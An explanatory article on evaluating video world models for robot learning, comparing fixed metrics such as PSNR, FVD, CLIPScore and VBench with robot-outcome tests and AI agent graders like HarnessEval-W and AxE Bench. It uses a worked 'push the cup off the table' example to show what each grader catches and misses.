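# AI agents as graders of model benchmarks: reasoning traces, reliability and bias

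## Benchmarks, graders and video world models

A benchmark is a standard test for machine-learning models. Its makers collect a set of cases, run each model on them, score every output, and rank the models by their average scores. The grader is whatever assigns the scores, which can be a person, a program, a formula or another model. In several of the newest benchmarks for generated video, the grader is an AI agent, a model that decides what to check in a clip, calls tools such as object trackers, and writes out its reasons along with its score.

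### Scoring with and without an answer key

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to psychological tests, with models as the test takers and cases as the test items. Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The model must name the digit, and the benchmark comes with the right answer for every image. Write $q_i$ for the $i$-th case, $k_i$ for its entry in the answer key, and $f(q_i)$ for what the model $f$ returns. The model's error over $n$ cases is then

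$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(q_i),\, k_i\big)$$

where $\ell$ measures the gap between the answer and the key. For MNIST, $\ell$ can simply be 0 when the digits match and 1 when they don't. The average also tells us roughly how the model would do on new cases, as long as the test cases played no part in its training, are independent samples from one source, and are numerous enough. None of these conditions concerns $\ell$ itself. They secure the step from a sample to a population, and a grader that makes the same mistake on every case can satisfy all three.

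This hardly matters with digits, because comparing two digits takes no judgment. But the formula requires a key $k_i$, and many tasks don't supply one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions for chat assistants. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A ten-line program can check the first letters but can't judge whether the post is engaging. Comparing the post with a reference answer doesn't help much either, since a good post may share hardly a phrase with it. Zheng and colleagues considered rule-based scoring extremely hard for such questions, and the usual measures of word overlap with a reference answer ineffective. Open-ended benchmarks usually replace the key with a rubric, a set of criteria by which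 the grader scores each output.

### A cup, a table and a generated clip

A video world model predicts, as video, what happens next, given past frames and an action or instruction. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, treat it as a probability distribution, which in simplified notation is

$$P(F \mid c, m, i)$$

$F$ stands for the future frames over a fixed number of steps, $c$ for the current camera view, $m$ for the motor commands over those steps, and $i$ for an instruction in ordinary language. They also count the instruction as a kind of action, one that specifies which future should come about rather than how the robot moves. Some models take in more than the current view. The one in *CLAP* (2026) also receives earlier frames, which carry information such as the robot's velocity. Models also differ in when they receive the controls. In *Reading, Writing,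 Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish passive models, which predict from frames alone; action-conditioned models, which receive the whole control sequence before they start; and interactive models, which accept new controls partway through.

Roboticists use video world models as simulators to try out candidate actions, train and test robot control programs, and produce extra training data. A clip that looks good but shows the wrong outcome is of little use for these purposes.

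For example, a test case might pair the instruction "push the cup off the table" with a first frame that shows a mug near the edge of a wooden table and a robot gripper beside it. The model returns a clip of a few seconds. One such video for one test case is called a rollout. In this rollout, the gripper might close in and the mug slide over the edge, drop, and come to rest on the floor. The grader then has to decide whether the model got the case right.

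A video world model's prediction can't be checked against an answer key, because more than one future can be correct. A mug, for example, could tip before it slides, or it could bounce or break. Benchmark makers can film the event once. *WorldOlympiad 2.0* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a reference video in each case, along with an instruction and initial observations, and gives the world model only the instruction and observations. But a video of the mug breaking doesn't prove that a rollout in which it bounces is wrong.

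In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) treat the right answer for a random process as a distribution of outcomes. They gave eleven video generators the same image and prompt 50 times for each of 50 scenarios, such as a coin toss. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video with text and answers in text, then applied a rubric to each clip and returned an outcome, such as heads or tails, or reported that it could not read one. For the half of the scenarios with known odds, Pu and colleagues compared the frequency of each outcome with its true odds. On their scale, a perfect match scores 0 and a 70/30 split from a fair coin scores 20. The best generator averaged 20.5 over the scenarios with enough readable clips. A grader that sees one clip at a time cannot detect this fault, because each coin toss might look fine on its own.

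Other faults do occur within a single clip, and Wu and colleagues usefully distinguish temporal coherence from world consistency. A video is temporally coherent if neighboring frames agree, without flicker or sudden jumps. It is world-consistent if the frames could have come from a possible course of events that obeys physics and keeps each object the same object. A video can have either property without the other. If the mug's handle changes sides while the gripper hides it, the frames may run smoothly even though no real mug behaves that way. A hard cut to a second camera breaks temporal coherence but not world consistency. A program can estimate temporal coherence from the pixels. World consistency is harder to estimate because it depends on possible events that nobody observes, so Wu and colleagues treat it as a target for evaluation, not as a metric.

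### Three kinds of automatic grader

The oldest kind of grader is the fixed metric, a score that the same formula or frozen network computes for every output. Fréchet Video Distance, the standard example, compares the statistics of a batch of generated clips with those of a batch of real ones. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it has no term for the instruction, so it does not measure whether anything pushed the mug.

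Fixed metrics can come closer to the task than that. Wang and colleagues recover the three-dimensional path of the handled object from both the rollout and the reference video, and measure how well the two paths agree. They average this score with many others, some of them from a VLM. Of the five models they tested, GR00T N1.6 had the highest overall average (0.643) but the lowest path score (0.239), so the average alone would not show that objects in its rollouts moved along the wrong paths. The models did not all run on the same cases, so the ranking needs some caution.

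A single-pass judge is a language model or VLM that reads the output and a prompt once and returns a verdict. For the mug, the prompt would contain the instruction and a rubric: did the gripper touch the mug before the mug moved, did the mug leave the table, and did it fall the way a mug falls? This kind of grader can take the instruction into account and explain its verdict in words. But if the benchmark passes it only 8 of 120 frames, and the moment of contact lies between two of them, its verdict on the contact is a guess.

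An agent grader runs checks and uses the results in its verdict. On the same clip, it might run a tracker on the mug, find that the mug starts to move at frame 41, view frames 38 to 44 at full resolution, see a gap between the gripper and the mug, and mark the push as physically wrong. Its reasoning trace is the record of this process, including its questions, the tool outputs, the intermediate findings and its stated reasons. A single-pass judge can also leave a trace, but it contains only the explanation the judge wrote.

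### What makes a grader an agent

"Agent" is a loose word in this field, as You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, had reason to know. In the survey's January 2026 version You and colleagues complained of exactly this looseness, and sorted the systems by how much autonomy they had. The November version has a stricter test, which starts from a formula for the single-pass judge:

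$$y = J(x, C)$$

The output under evaluation is $x$, here the clip. The context $C$ includes the instruction, the rubric and perhaps a reference video. The judge model $J$ gives a verdict $y$, which may be a score, a preference or a critique. It can base $y$ only on $x$, $C$ and what it learned in training.

An agent grader goes through a loop before it decides:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad y = g(s_T)$$

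The state $s_t$ is the information the grader has recorded at step $t$, and $s_0$ contains only the clip and the context. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, for instance "track the mug". $\Omega$ carries out the action and returns an observation $o_t$, in this case a list of positions. The update rule $u$ adds the observation to the state. After $T$ steps, $g$ turns the final state into the verdict.

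The policy can be a script that runs the same checks on every clip, a plan that the grader draws up for each case, or a plan that it revises as findings come in. You et al. require only that at least one step obtains evidence, tests a particular claim, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and that the grader uses the result in a later assessment or in the verdict. The table applies their boundary cases to the mug.

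| Procedure | Agent grader? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One VLM call that reasons at length and then scores | No | It contains no separate check |
| Nine identical calls and a majority vote | No | The vote only counts repeated verdicts |
| A "physicist", a "roboticist" and a "film critic" each give an overall score, and a program averages them | No | The names differ but the task is the same |
| A written plan of checks that the grader never runs | No | The plan yields no findings |
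| One model checks the contact, another the fall, and a program combines the results | Yes | Each model tests a particular claim |
| A second model reads the first one's critique and revises the score | Yes | The revision uses another check's findings |
| A fixed script runs a tracker and hands the positions to a judge | Yes | The verdict uses new evidence |

Voting smooths out chance differences between calls, but it is excluded because all the calls can lack the same evidence. If all nine calls use the same 8 frames and the contact happens between two of those frames, the contact is missing from every call's input, so their agreement adds no evidence about it.

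The test covers only procedure, so a system can pass it and still grade worse than a single-pass judge. It is also unclear how far the survey's case for agents applies to video. You et al. argue mainly from text and software, where decisive evidence often lies outside the material given to the judge. An agent can find that evidence by, for example, running a program or checking whether a file exists. With a generated clip, there is no real mug or floor to inspect. Apart from outside facts, such as how ceramic breaks, all the evidence is in the pixels from the start, and the agent can only examine them more closely by cropping, tracking and measuring. Whether this improves the scores is an empirical question.

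WorldOlympiad 2.0 is a borderline case of an agent acting as a grader. An agent runs the whole benchmark, building test scenes, adapting them to each model's interface, and repairing its own tools when something fails. However, the scoring rules stay fixed and the scores come from formulas and VLM ratings, so the agent makes most of its choices outside the grading.

### From MT-Bench to agent-graded video

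The single-pass judge became a standard tool with MT-Bench in June 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) used agents to evaluate other agents on programming tasks, on the ground that looking only at the final result misses the steps that led to it. An agent-based video grader, VideoGen-Eval, appeared as early as March 2025. *Open Evaluation Agent* (2026), which cites it, is also an agent system and grades both generated images and video. In August 2026, *HarnessEval-W* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) published agent-made scores for 18 world models, and WorldOlympiad 2.0 came out on December 1.

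### Two questions about a score

Chen et al. justify their approach with the claim that "what makes an evaluation trustworthy is the reasoning that justifies the score". This conflates whether a score is right with whether someone else can check it. Anyone with the code and the clips can recompute a fixed metric, but the result may have little to do with whether a mug in the video falls realistically. An agent grader may reach the correct verdict using a commercial model that its owner later withdraws, so outsiders can read the trace but can't rerun the evaluation. The trace can also mislead, and You et al. warn that a verdict may look well supported even though a step behind it failed. For example, if the tracker followed the gripper instead of the mug, every later finding about the mug would describe the wrong object.

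## What fixed metrics measure in generated video, and what they miss

A good test of a fixed metric is a generated video for "push the cup off the table" in which the gripper stops a centimeter short of the cup, but the cup slides off the edge anyway. Everything looks normal except the cause of the motion, which is the part a robot would need to learn from.

### Pixel error against a reference

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each generated frame with the frame at the same moment of a real video. For a frame with $N$ pixel values,

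$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j - r_j)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where $x_j$ is the generated value, $r_j$ the reference value and $M$ the largest possible value, usually 255. Higher is better.

Suppose a grayscale frame of 256 by 256 pixels matches the reference except for a strip of table, 4 pixels wide and 20 tall, visible between the gripper and the mug it should be touching. If those 80 pixels are each off by 100 levels, the MSE is about 12 and the PSNR is 37.3 decibels. In a second rollout, the gripper touches the mug, but the whole frame is 10 levels too bright, so the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 decibels. The frame with the gap scores 9 decibels higher because PSNR weights all pixels equally and the gap covers only 80 of the 65,536.

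PSNR also treats the reference as the only correct future. If the mug falls left half the time and right the other half, the frame with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which shows two half-transparent mugs. This impossible frame gets a higher PSNR than a sharp, realistic fall on the wrong side.

### Fréchet Video Distance

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, proposed Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) partly because earlier studies had found that PSNR tracks viewers' judgments poorly. FVD needs real clips but doesn't pair them with generated ones. The program runs every clip in both batches through I3D, a network that learned to recognize human actions in YouTube videos, and records the network's output scores as the clip's features. It then computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features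 in the real batch ($r$) and the generated batch ($g$), treats each batch as a Gaussian distribution, and calculates

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

With a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The distance therefore grows as the batches differ more in average or spread. *Beyond FVD* (2024) explains that the Gaussian assumption is made for convenience, because the distance is intractable without it. The estimates are also noisy. Two batches of real clips from the same source have an FVD above zero, and fair comparisons need equal sample sizes.

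FVD scores a batch of videos, so it can't flag a single clip in which an object is pushed without being touched. If every clip in the batch had this error, the score would reflect it only if I3D's features register contact. No study cited here tests that directly, but the evidence on motion in general isn't encouraging. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) distorted real videos in two ways, applying either the same distortion to every frame of a clip or a new one to each frame, which made the clip flicker. Single-frame quality differed by at most about 1% between the two versions. The flicker raised FVD by 35.7% on a set of sky videos but by only 3.6% on a set of faces. In another comparison, the flickering clips had slightly milder distortions and got a better (lower) FVD than the clips without flicker, 310.52 against 317.10.

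In their second experiment, Ge and colleagues removed motion altogether. They took 16,384 clips from a generator, replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times, and searched for a selection of 2,048 that minimized FVD. Across ten pairings of generator and dataset, selection lowered the FVD of the frozen clips by 32% to 55%. For one generator of sky videos, the selected frozen clips scored 115.55, better than the 157.13 its ordinary moving clips scored.

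They trace the bias to I3D's training. A network can recognize "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, without following the musician's hands. When they replaced I3D with a version of VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned mainly by filling in hidden parts of unlabeled videos, selection lowered the distance by only 5% to 13%. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, reached a similar result by splitting the distance into directions in feature space. For clips with flickering motion blur, ten directions that track appearance carried 66% of the I3D distance, and ten that track flicker carried 27%. With VideoMAE-v2 the shares were 18% and 61%. (The two groups of directions overlap, so the shares needn't sum to 100%.)

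### Matching text to frames with CLIP

CLIP is a network that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where an image and a fitting caption should point in similar directions. *CLIPScore* (2021) made a metric of this, which *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) writes as

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

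where $c$ is the caption's vector and $v$ the image's. The factor 2.5 only makes the numbers easier to read. For video, the usual variant computes the similarity between the prompt and each frame, then averages over frames.

Because the score is an average over frames, it doesn't depend on their order. A clip of a mug sliding off a table gets the same score when it is played backward and the mug leaps up from the floor. The hovering push should also score well, because its frames contain a gripper, a mug and a table, and lack only a momentary relation between two of them, the contact between gripper and mug. *Video Is Worth a Thousand Images* (2024), a survey of long video generation, lists object interactions and actions among the things CLIP handles badly. The score also has no obvious pass mark. According to *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language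 Models* (2026), similarities of this kind serve to rank matches, but they fall in too narrow a range to track partial mismatches with a long text.

### VBench and other batteries

*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single number hides a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. It splits video quality into 16 dimensions, each with about 100 prompts and its own scoring method. The table gives the likely outcome for the hovering push on seven of them.

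| Dimension | How VBench scores it | Likely outcome for the hovering push |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Similarity of image features across frames | High, since the mug keeps its appearance |
| Background consistency | Similarity of CLIP features across frames | High, since the room doesn't change |
| Motion smoothness | A network for filling in frames tests how predictable the motion is | High, since a steady slide is easy to fill in |
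| Dynamic degree | An optical-flow network estimates how much moves | Acceptable, since the arm and mug both move |
| Imaging quality | A network looks for blur, noise and overexposure | High, since the frames are sharp |
| Object class | A detector looks for the object in the prompt | High, since there is a mug |
| Spatial relationship | Rules check the relative positions of objects | High if the mug ends up in the right place |

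Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because a completely static video can do well on the other temporal dimensions. However, none of the 16 dimensions measures what caused a movement. Their check against human preferences can't reveal this gap, because annotators judged each dimension separately and nobody asked them about physical contact.

VBench is still in use. *VBench++* (2024) extended it with tests of trustworthiness and a running leaderboard. *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026) reports six VBench dimensions and then averages them into a single number, the kind of score VBench was designed to replace.

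### Good scores and useful worlds

Robotics researchers have compared fixed-metric scores for generated video with what a robot can do using that video. These comparisons usually involve a robot policy, the program that turns camera images into arm movements.

In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 14 models on 16 video metrics, using 500 test videos of simulated two-armed robots. They rescaled the metrics and averaged them into one score, which correlated with human ratings at 0.825. They also tested six of the models in two practical roles. The score correlated at 0.600 with a model's usefulness as a source of training videos for a policy, and at 0.360 with its usefulness as a planner, whose predicted video another network converts into movements.

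These two correlations are weak evidence by themselves. If each was calculated from the six models, the 95% interval around 0.360 runs from about −0.64 to 0.91. The score also combines fixed metrics with VLM output, since a VLM rated three of the 16 components and wrote the captions for a fourth. The raw success rates are more convincing. World models used as planners succeeded in at most 20% of attempts to adjust a bottle and 35% of attempts to click a bell, while an ordinary policy trained on real data succeeded in 77% and 66%.

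In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) present WoW-World-Eval, a benchmark with 609 samples of robot manipulation and 22 metrics, including PSNR, FVD and several ratings by GPT-4o. The overall score correlated at 0.93 with the ratings of 15 experts. For nine tasks, they also ran the generated videos through an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers a robot's movements from video, and had a real robot carry out those movements.

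| Model | Overall score | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hailuo | 52.55 | 2.47% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 50.74 | 18.52% |
| WoW-wan | 47.66 | 40.74% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 44.40 | 8.64% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 41.93 | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 41.18 | 0% |
| CogVideoX | 40.12 | 0% |
| Kling | 37.93 | 9.88% |

Fan and colleagues say that robot success correlates with their score. Across these eight rows, the correlation is about 0.37, and the top-scoring model almost always failed. The test may also favor videos that resemble the project's own robot data, because the WoW models are the team's own and the inverse dynamics model comes from the same project. Kling had the lowest overall score but the highest score for physical law (68.02). In one example clip, its scene stayed still, so there was little motion that could break the laws of physics.

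*World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it suggests which metrics to prefer. In its closed-loop tests, an agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and a second component picks the best. The agent acts on that plan, looks at the real result, and starts again. In one task, with 551 episodes, the agent had to move around and identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50.27% of the time without a world model, 58.26% with the video generator Wan2.1 as released, and 62.61% after the team trained Wan2.1 further on videos labeled with actions. Across models, success was only loosely related to visual quality and more clearly related to controllability, meaning how closely the predicted view matched the real view after the same action.

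Zhang and colleagues measured controllability with LPIPS, which uses a frozen network to compute the distance between images. This fixed metric compared the model's prediction with the actual result of the action, and it predicted success better than visual quality did. On robot manipulation, though, even the best world model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more episodes in 200.

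Results from driving are also mixed. *Is Your Driving World Model an All-Around Player?* (Kong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that driving software scored 71% to 79% when its decisions had no effect on the generated scene. When its decisions changed the scene, it completed only 6% to 14% of routes. Yet the model with the lowest FVD, DiST-4D, also produced useful video. Object detection on its clips scored 33.22%, against 21.96% for OpenDWM, which had the second-lowest FVD. A low FVD is evidently some indication that a model's video is useful, but it can't replace testing usefulness directly.

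### The case for fixed metrics

A fixed metric gives the same score in any year and any laboratory if the clips, code and settings are the same. It also takes little work to run, so a developer can use it after every stage of training. Unterthiner and colleagues examined 3,000 models in their FVD study, whereas Kong and colleagues needed more than 930 hours of human work to collect 26,808 ratings. PSNR and FVD don't take explanations or model names as input, so a persuasive description or a famous name can't raise the score.

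The strongest argument, in my absence of a better word, is stability of error.

Researchers can study a fixed metric's faults once and apply the findings to every score computed with it. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that I3D is biased, and Lee and Kim analyzed the same network in 2026. Both results are relevant to I3D-based FVD scores going back to 2018. A similar finding about a commercial judge model may not hold for the next version.

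A fixed metric is sometimes the better tool. In one navigation test in *World-In-World*, the agent had to reach the spot where a given photograph was taken. It succeeded 43.05% of the time when a VLM chose among the imagined plans, and 47.92% when LPIPS was used to choose the plan whose predicted view was closest to the photograph. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that world models should be judged by the decisions they support, but they accept video quality as a proper target for models meant only to generate video.

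Most fixed metrics contain learned networks, which have biases of their own. FVD depends on I3D, and the text-match score depends on CLIP. VBench measures flicker as a plain difference between pixels, but nearly all its other dimensions rely on a pretrained network. Freezing a network makes its bias repeatable but doesn't reduce it. Lee and Kim give an example from still images, using FID, the counterpart of FVD. When an image generator took more steps, its pictures scored higher on a model of human preferences, but FID rose, which counts as worse. Two-thirds of the increase lay along one direction, associated with simple compositions, because the generated pictures drifted toward single subjects and away from the cluttered reference photographs. An engineer who accepts a faster method because FID hasn't risen may therefore be accepting worse pictures.

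Fixed metrics aren't safe from gaming either. The frozen sky videos beat moving ones because an optimizer had selected them for their FVD.

### Scoring by consequences

A third option is to measure how well a robot does when it learns, plans or is tested in the generated world, instead of judging the video itself. This can catch the hovering push, because an inverse dynamics model should infer a movement that ends a centimeter short. If a real robot repeated that movement, its gripper would stop in the air and the mug would stay on the table.

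Such tests take a lot of computation. Shang and colleagues ran their video metrics on 14 models but the training and planning tests on only six, with two tasks and 100 attempts at each. The result also depends on how much computation the tester uses. In *World-In-World*, raising the average number of generated futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased one model's success rate from 53.36% to 60.98%.

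These metrics are also limited because they score a whole pipeline, not just the world model. Yu and colleagues point out that when another network has to infer the actions from a video, the result reflects that network as well as the world model. The result can also depend heavily on the policy. In manipulation results from Zhang and colleagues, the same world model raised one policy's success rate by 2 percentage points and a weaker policy's by 20.7.

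Some of these tests also use a model as a grader. Shang and colleagues also had five policies act inside generated worlds, to see whether their success rates there matched those in a conventional simulator. A VLM judged whether each generated episode succeeded. Success rates were higher in both world models tested than in the simulator, but the comparison can't show whether the videos showed success too often or the VLM judged them too leniently.

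Even a clear failure on a real robot doesn't reveal the cause. If the mug stays on the table, the video may have shown the gripper pushing without touching the mug, the inverse dynamics model may have misestimated the distance, or the gripper may have slipped. A faulty video can also pass if the arm overshoots by a centimeter and knocks the mug off. To find out which of these happened, someone has to check the clip to see whether the gripper touched the mug.

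## How agent graders turn a generated video into a score

To score a video of a gripper and a mug, an agent grader has to decide to check whether they touch, find the frames where contact should happen, examine them, and turn the finding into a score. Three systems from 2026 divide this work differently. In HarnessEval-W, a lead agent plans the checks and writes the verdict. In AxE Bench, a VLM turns the clip into a list of timed events, and a formula scores the list. In RoboGaze, specialists (VLM calls with narrow instructions) look for faults, and a critic discards unsupported findings.

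### HarnessEval-W: an agent plans the checks

Each case in HarnessEval-W pairs an initial observation with a sequence of interactions, and tests whether a world model keeps its world coherent or changes it correctly. After the model generates a rollout, a parent agent reads the case and breaks the question of whether the rollout is right into measurable sub-questions. It starts a sub-agent for each one and gives it the relevant context and a set of diagnostic tools. The parent then checks the evidence the sub-agents return and combines it into a final verdict. Chen and colleagues call the record of this process an evidence tree. The verdict is the root, each branch is a sub-answer, and each sub-answer rests on particular evidence, such as a measurement or a frame.

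Many of the tools are fixed metrics. The network weights that Chen and colleagues released for running the benchmark include a network that rates image quality, a network for filling in frames (VBench measures motion smoothness with one of these), software that estimates depth and camera movement, and CLIP. Another network predicts which images people will like, and one more rates visual plausibility. The agent chooses among the tools and interprets their output for each clip, whereas VBench's smoothness score always counts smooth motion in a clip's favor. Smooth motion is a good sign when a mug slides across a table, but it can be a bad sign in a collision, because a struck object should change speed abruptly.

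This collision example is invented, but its steps match the published description. The first frame shows a wooden ball rolling toward an empty mug, and the instruction is for the ball to hit the mug. In the rollout, the ball arrives, the mug moves away, and the motion looks normal at full speed. The parent might generate five questions.

| Sub-question | Check | Finding | Sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
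| Does the ball reach the mug? | Track both and measure the gap | The gap closes at frame 52 | Yes |
| Does the mug stay still until then? | Compare its positions before frame 52 | It starts to move at frame 48 | No |
| Do the speeds change as they should? | Compare speeds before and after | The ball slows and the mug speeds up | Yes |
| Do both objects keep their shape? | Compare close-ups across frames | No visible change | Yes |
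| Does the camera stay still? | Estimate camera movement | Almost none | Yes |

The parent has four answers in the rollout's favor and one against it. Before it accepts the unfavorable answer, it should check whether four frames is more than the tracker's margin of error, and whether a moving camera could have made a stationary mug appear to drift. The last row rules out camera movement. Timing the mug didn't require the sub-agent to check the camera, so the parent has to connect the two findings. The third row also depends on an assumption about the mug's weight, which affects how much it should speed up and which no tool can measure from the picture.

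The parent agent then gives a verdict, but the published description has no formula for it. Four out of five could mean a score of 80, or it could mean a fail because a mug that moves before anything hits it makes the rollout useless as a prediction. The parent agent decides this case by case, so it may give different verdicts to two models that made the same mistake, each with a complete evidence tree.

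Splitting up the question also creates more chances for error. If each of the five sub-answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). A strict parent agent that fails a clip if any sub-answer reports a flaw would then fail 23% of flawless clips. Real errors won't be independent, and the parent's review should catch some of them, but a benchmark maker has to measure how many.

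Chen and colleagues deliberately use no fixed rubric, which makes sense because a collision calls for different questions than a mug that leaves the picture and comes back. But this makes scores harder to compare. If the parent agent writes new questions for every rollout, two world models can face different tests on the same case, and the one whose rollout happened to prompt a question about timing is at a disadvantage. The benchmark is also "live", meaning that outsiders can contribute new cases and new skills for the agents, so a score from August and one from December may come from different graders.

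HarnessEval-W has 330 cases. One hundred are public, and a private set is withheld so that developers can't tune their models to it. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the verdicts "closely align with human preferences", but they give no figure there, so the phrase could mean anything from near-perfect agreement to a loose correlation between rankings. Neither the abstract nor the dataset card reports how often a second run returns the same verdict. Agreement with humans and consistency across runs are the two numbers that matter most for a grader with this much freedom.

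### AxE Bench: a model describes and a formula scores

The last step of grading in AxE Bench (short for agent × environment) is arithmetic. *AxE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from 1,103 recordings: 939 of people handling everyday objects and 164 of simulated robots. A video model receives the first frame of a recording and a text prompt, and some models also receive the camera's path. The grader turns the generated video and the full recording, which serves as the reference, into timelines of events, then compares the timelines rather than the pixels.

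An event consists of a start time, an end time and a description of what happens in between. The grader produces the events in three steps:

1. A VLM watches the video and drafts a timeline. It also lists the claims in its draft that the frames it has seen don't settle, such as whether a hand has fully left the picture. Each one becomes a question with a time window.
2. For each question, a segmentation model, SAM 3.1, outlines the object concerned in one frame. The grader checks the outline, and SAM then tracks the object through the window.
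3. The VLM receives the video again, together with its draft, the questions and the frames with the outlines drawn in. It revises the descriptions and times, and cites the moments that support each change.

SAM only shows where an object is. What an action means, and whether it succeeded, remains up to the VLM.

For the hovering push, the VLM's draft might well read "the gripper pushes the mug off the table", since that is what such a clip would normally show. If the VLM lists the contact as doubtful, SAM outlines the gripper and the mug, the outlines don't touch, and the revised event reads "the mug slides off the table by itself". If the VLM doesn't list the contact, SAM doesn't check it, and only the VLM's second viewing could catch the mistake. The design is therefore weakest against confident errors, because SAM checks only the claims that the VLM lists as doubtful.

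Once both timelines exist, the program looks for pairs of events that happen at about the same time. Its measure is temporal intersection over union (tIoU), the time two events share divided by the total time they cover together. A pair needs a tIoU of at least 0.5 to be eligible. A language model acting as judge then reads the two descriptions and decides whether they report the same object, action, direction and outcome. With invented times, the hovering push might come out like this:

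| Reference event | Generated event | tIoU | Same content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper approaches the mug (0 to 1.6 s) | Gripper approaches the mug (0 to 1.8 s) | 0.89 | Yes |
| Gripper pushes the mug over the edge (1.6 to 2.8 s) | Mug slides over the edge by itself (1.8 to 3.0 s) | 0.71 | No |
| Mug falls and comes to rest (2.8 to 4.0 s) | Mug falls and comes to rest (3.0 to 3.8 s) | 0.67 | Yes |
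| None | Gripper withdraws (3.8 to 5.0 s) | n/a | n/a |

Let $N_r$ be the number of reference events and $N_g$ the number of generated events, here 3 and 4. The program first pairs events by time alone, each with at most one partner, and counts the matches $M_t$. Of these, $S_t$ also pass the judge. It then pairs the events a second time, using only pairs that pass both tests, and counts the matches $M_j$. The scores, multiplied by 100, are

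$$\text{Timing} = \frac{2M_t}{N_r+N_g}, \qquad \text{Content} = \frac{S_t}{M_t}, \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{2M_j}{N_r+N_g}$$

In the example, $M_t = 3$ and $S_t = M_j = 2$. Out of 100, Timing scores 85.7 ($6/7$), Content 66.7 ($2/3$) and Fidelity 57.1 ($4/7$).

The second round of pairing rarely matters. When the events on a timeline don't overlap, two of them can't both share more than half of the same reference event, so an event almost never has more than one possible partner. Fidelity then equals Timing times Content. In the reported results for Wan 3.0, the best model, that product is 13.00 and Fidelity is 13.01.

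Some choices in the formula are also debatable. Every event counts the same, so the hovering push loses only one match, even though it makes the clip useless for training a robot. If the VLM had missed the gap, Fidelity would have been 85.7, so 28.6 points depend on how it described one event. The withdrawing gripper also lowers the score, although nothing is wrong with it. Without that fourth event, Fidelity would have been 66.7. And if the VLM had described the fall and the landing as separate events in one video but as a single event in the other, the tIoU could have dropped below 0.5 and the match would have been lost, even though the clip was the same.

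Like PSNR, the method penalizes correct futures that differ from the reference, though it tolerates much more variation. A different shade of mug or a slightly later fall doesn't lower the score, but the judge compares direction and outcome, so a fall on the other side of the table can count as a mismatch.

#### What the scores look like

Xu and colleagues tested twenty models. Thirteen take an image and text, and seven also take a camera path. The table shows the four commercial models, the best open model, and the best and worst of the models that take a camera path. (The last two columns are explained below.)

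| Model | Timing | Content | Fidelity | Stability | AxE Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | 49.71 | 26.16 | 13.01 | 0.55 | 7.10 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 52.92 | 23.72 | 12.55 | 0.54 | 6.79 |
| Kling 4.0 | 49.92 | 24.56 | 12.26 | 0.49 | 5.98 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 52.26 | 23.38 | 12.22 | 0.42 | 5.12 |
| MiniMax H3 | 52.04 | 19.30 | 10.06 | 0.39 | 3.97 |
| AlayaWorld | 32.32 | 13.78 | 4.45 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
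| Evoke Turbo | 42.98 | 1.54 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that generated events often happen at the right time but rarely show the right content. The claim about content is well supported. In one example a marker turns into a second spoon, and in another a hand touches every block in a row when it should push the first. The claim about timing is weaker, because Evoke Turbo gets almost no content right and still scores 43 on Timing, only 7 points below Wan 3.0. Much of the Timing score may come from chance, since any short clip divides into a few events of similar length, and some of them will line up with the reference by accident.

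It's also hard to say how bad a Fidelity of 13 is. The hovering push in the made-up example scored 57, more than four times the best model's score. The videos surely account for part of the shortfall, but the VLM may also have divided or described the two timelines differently. Grading a second real recording of the same task in the same way would show what score a perfect model would probably get, but Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

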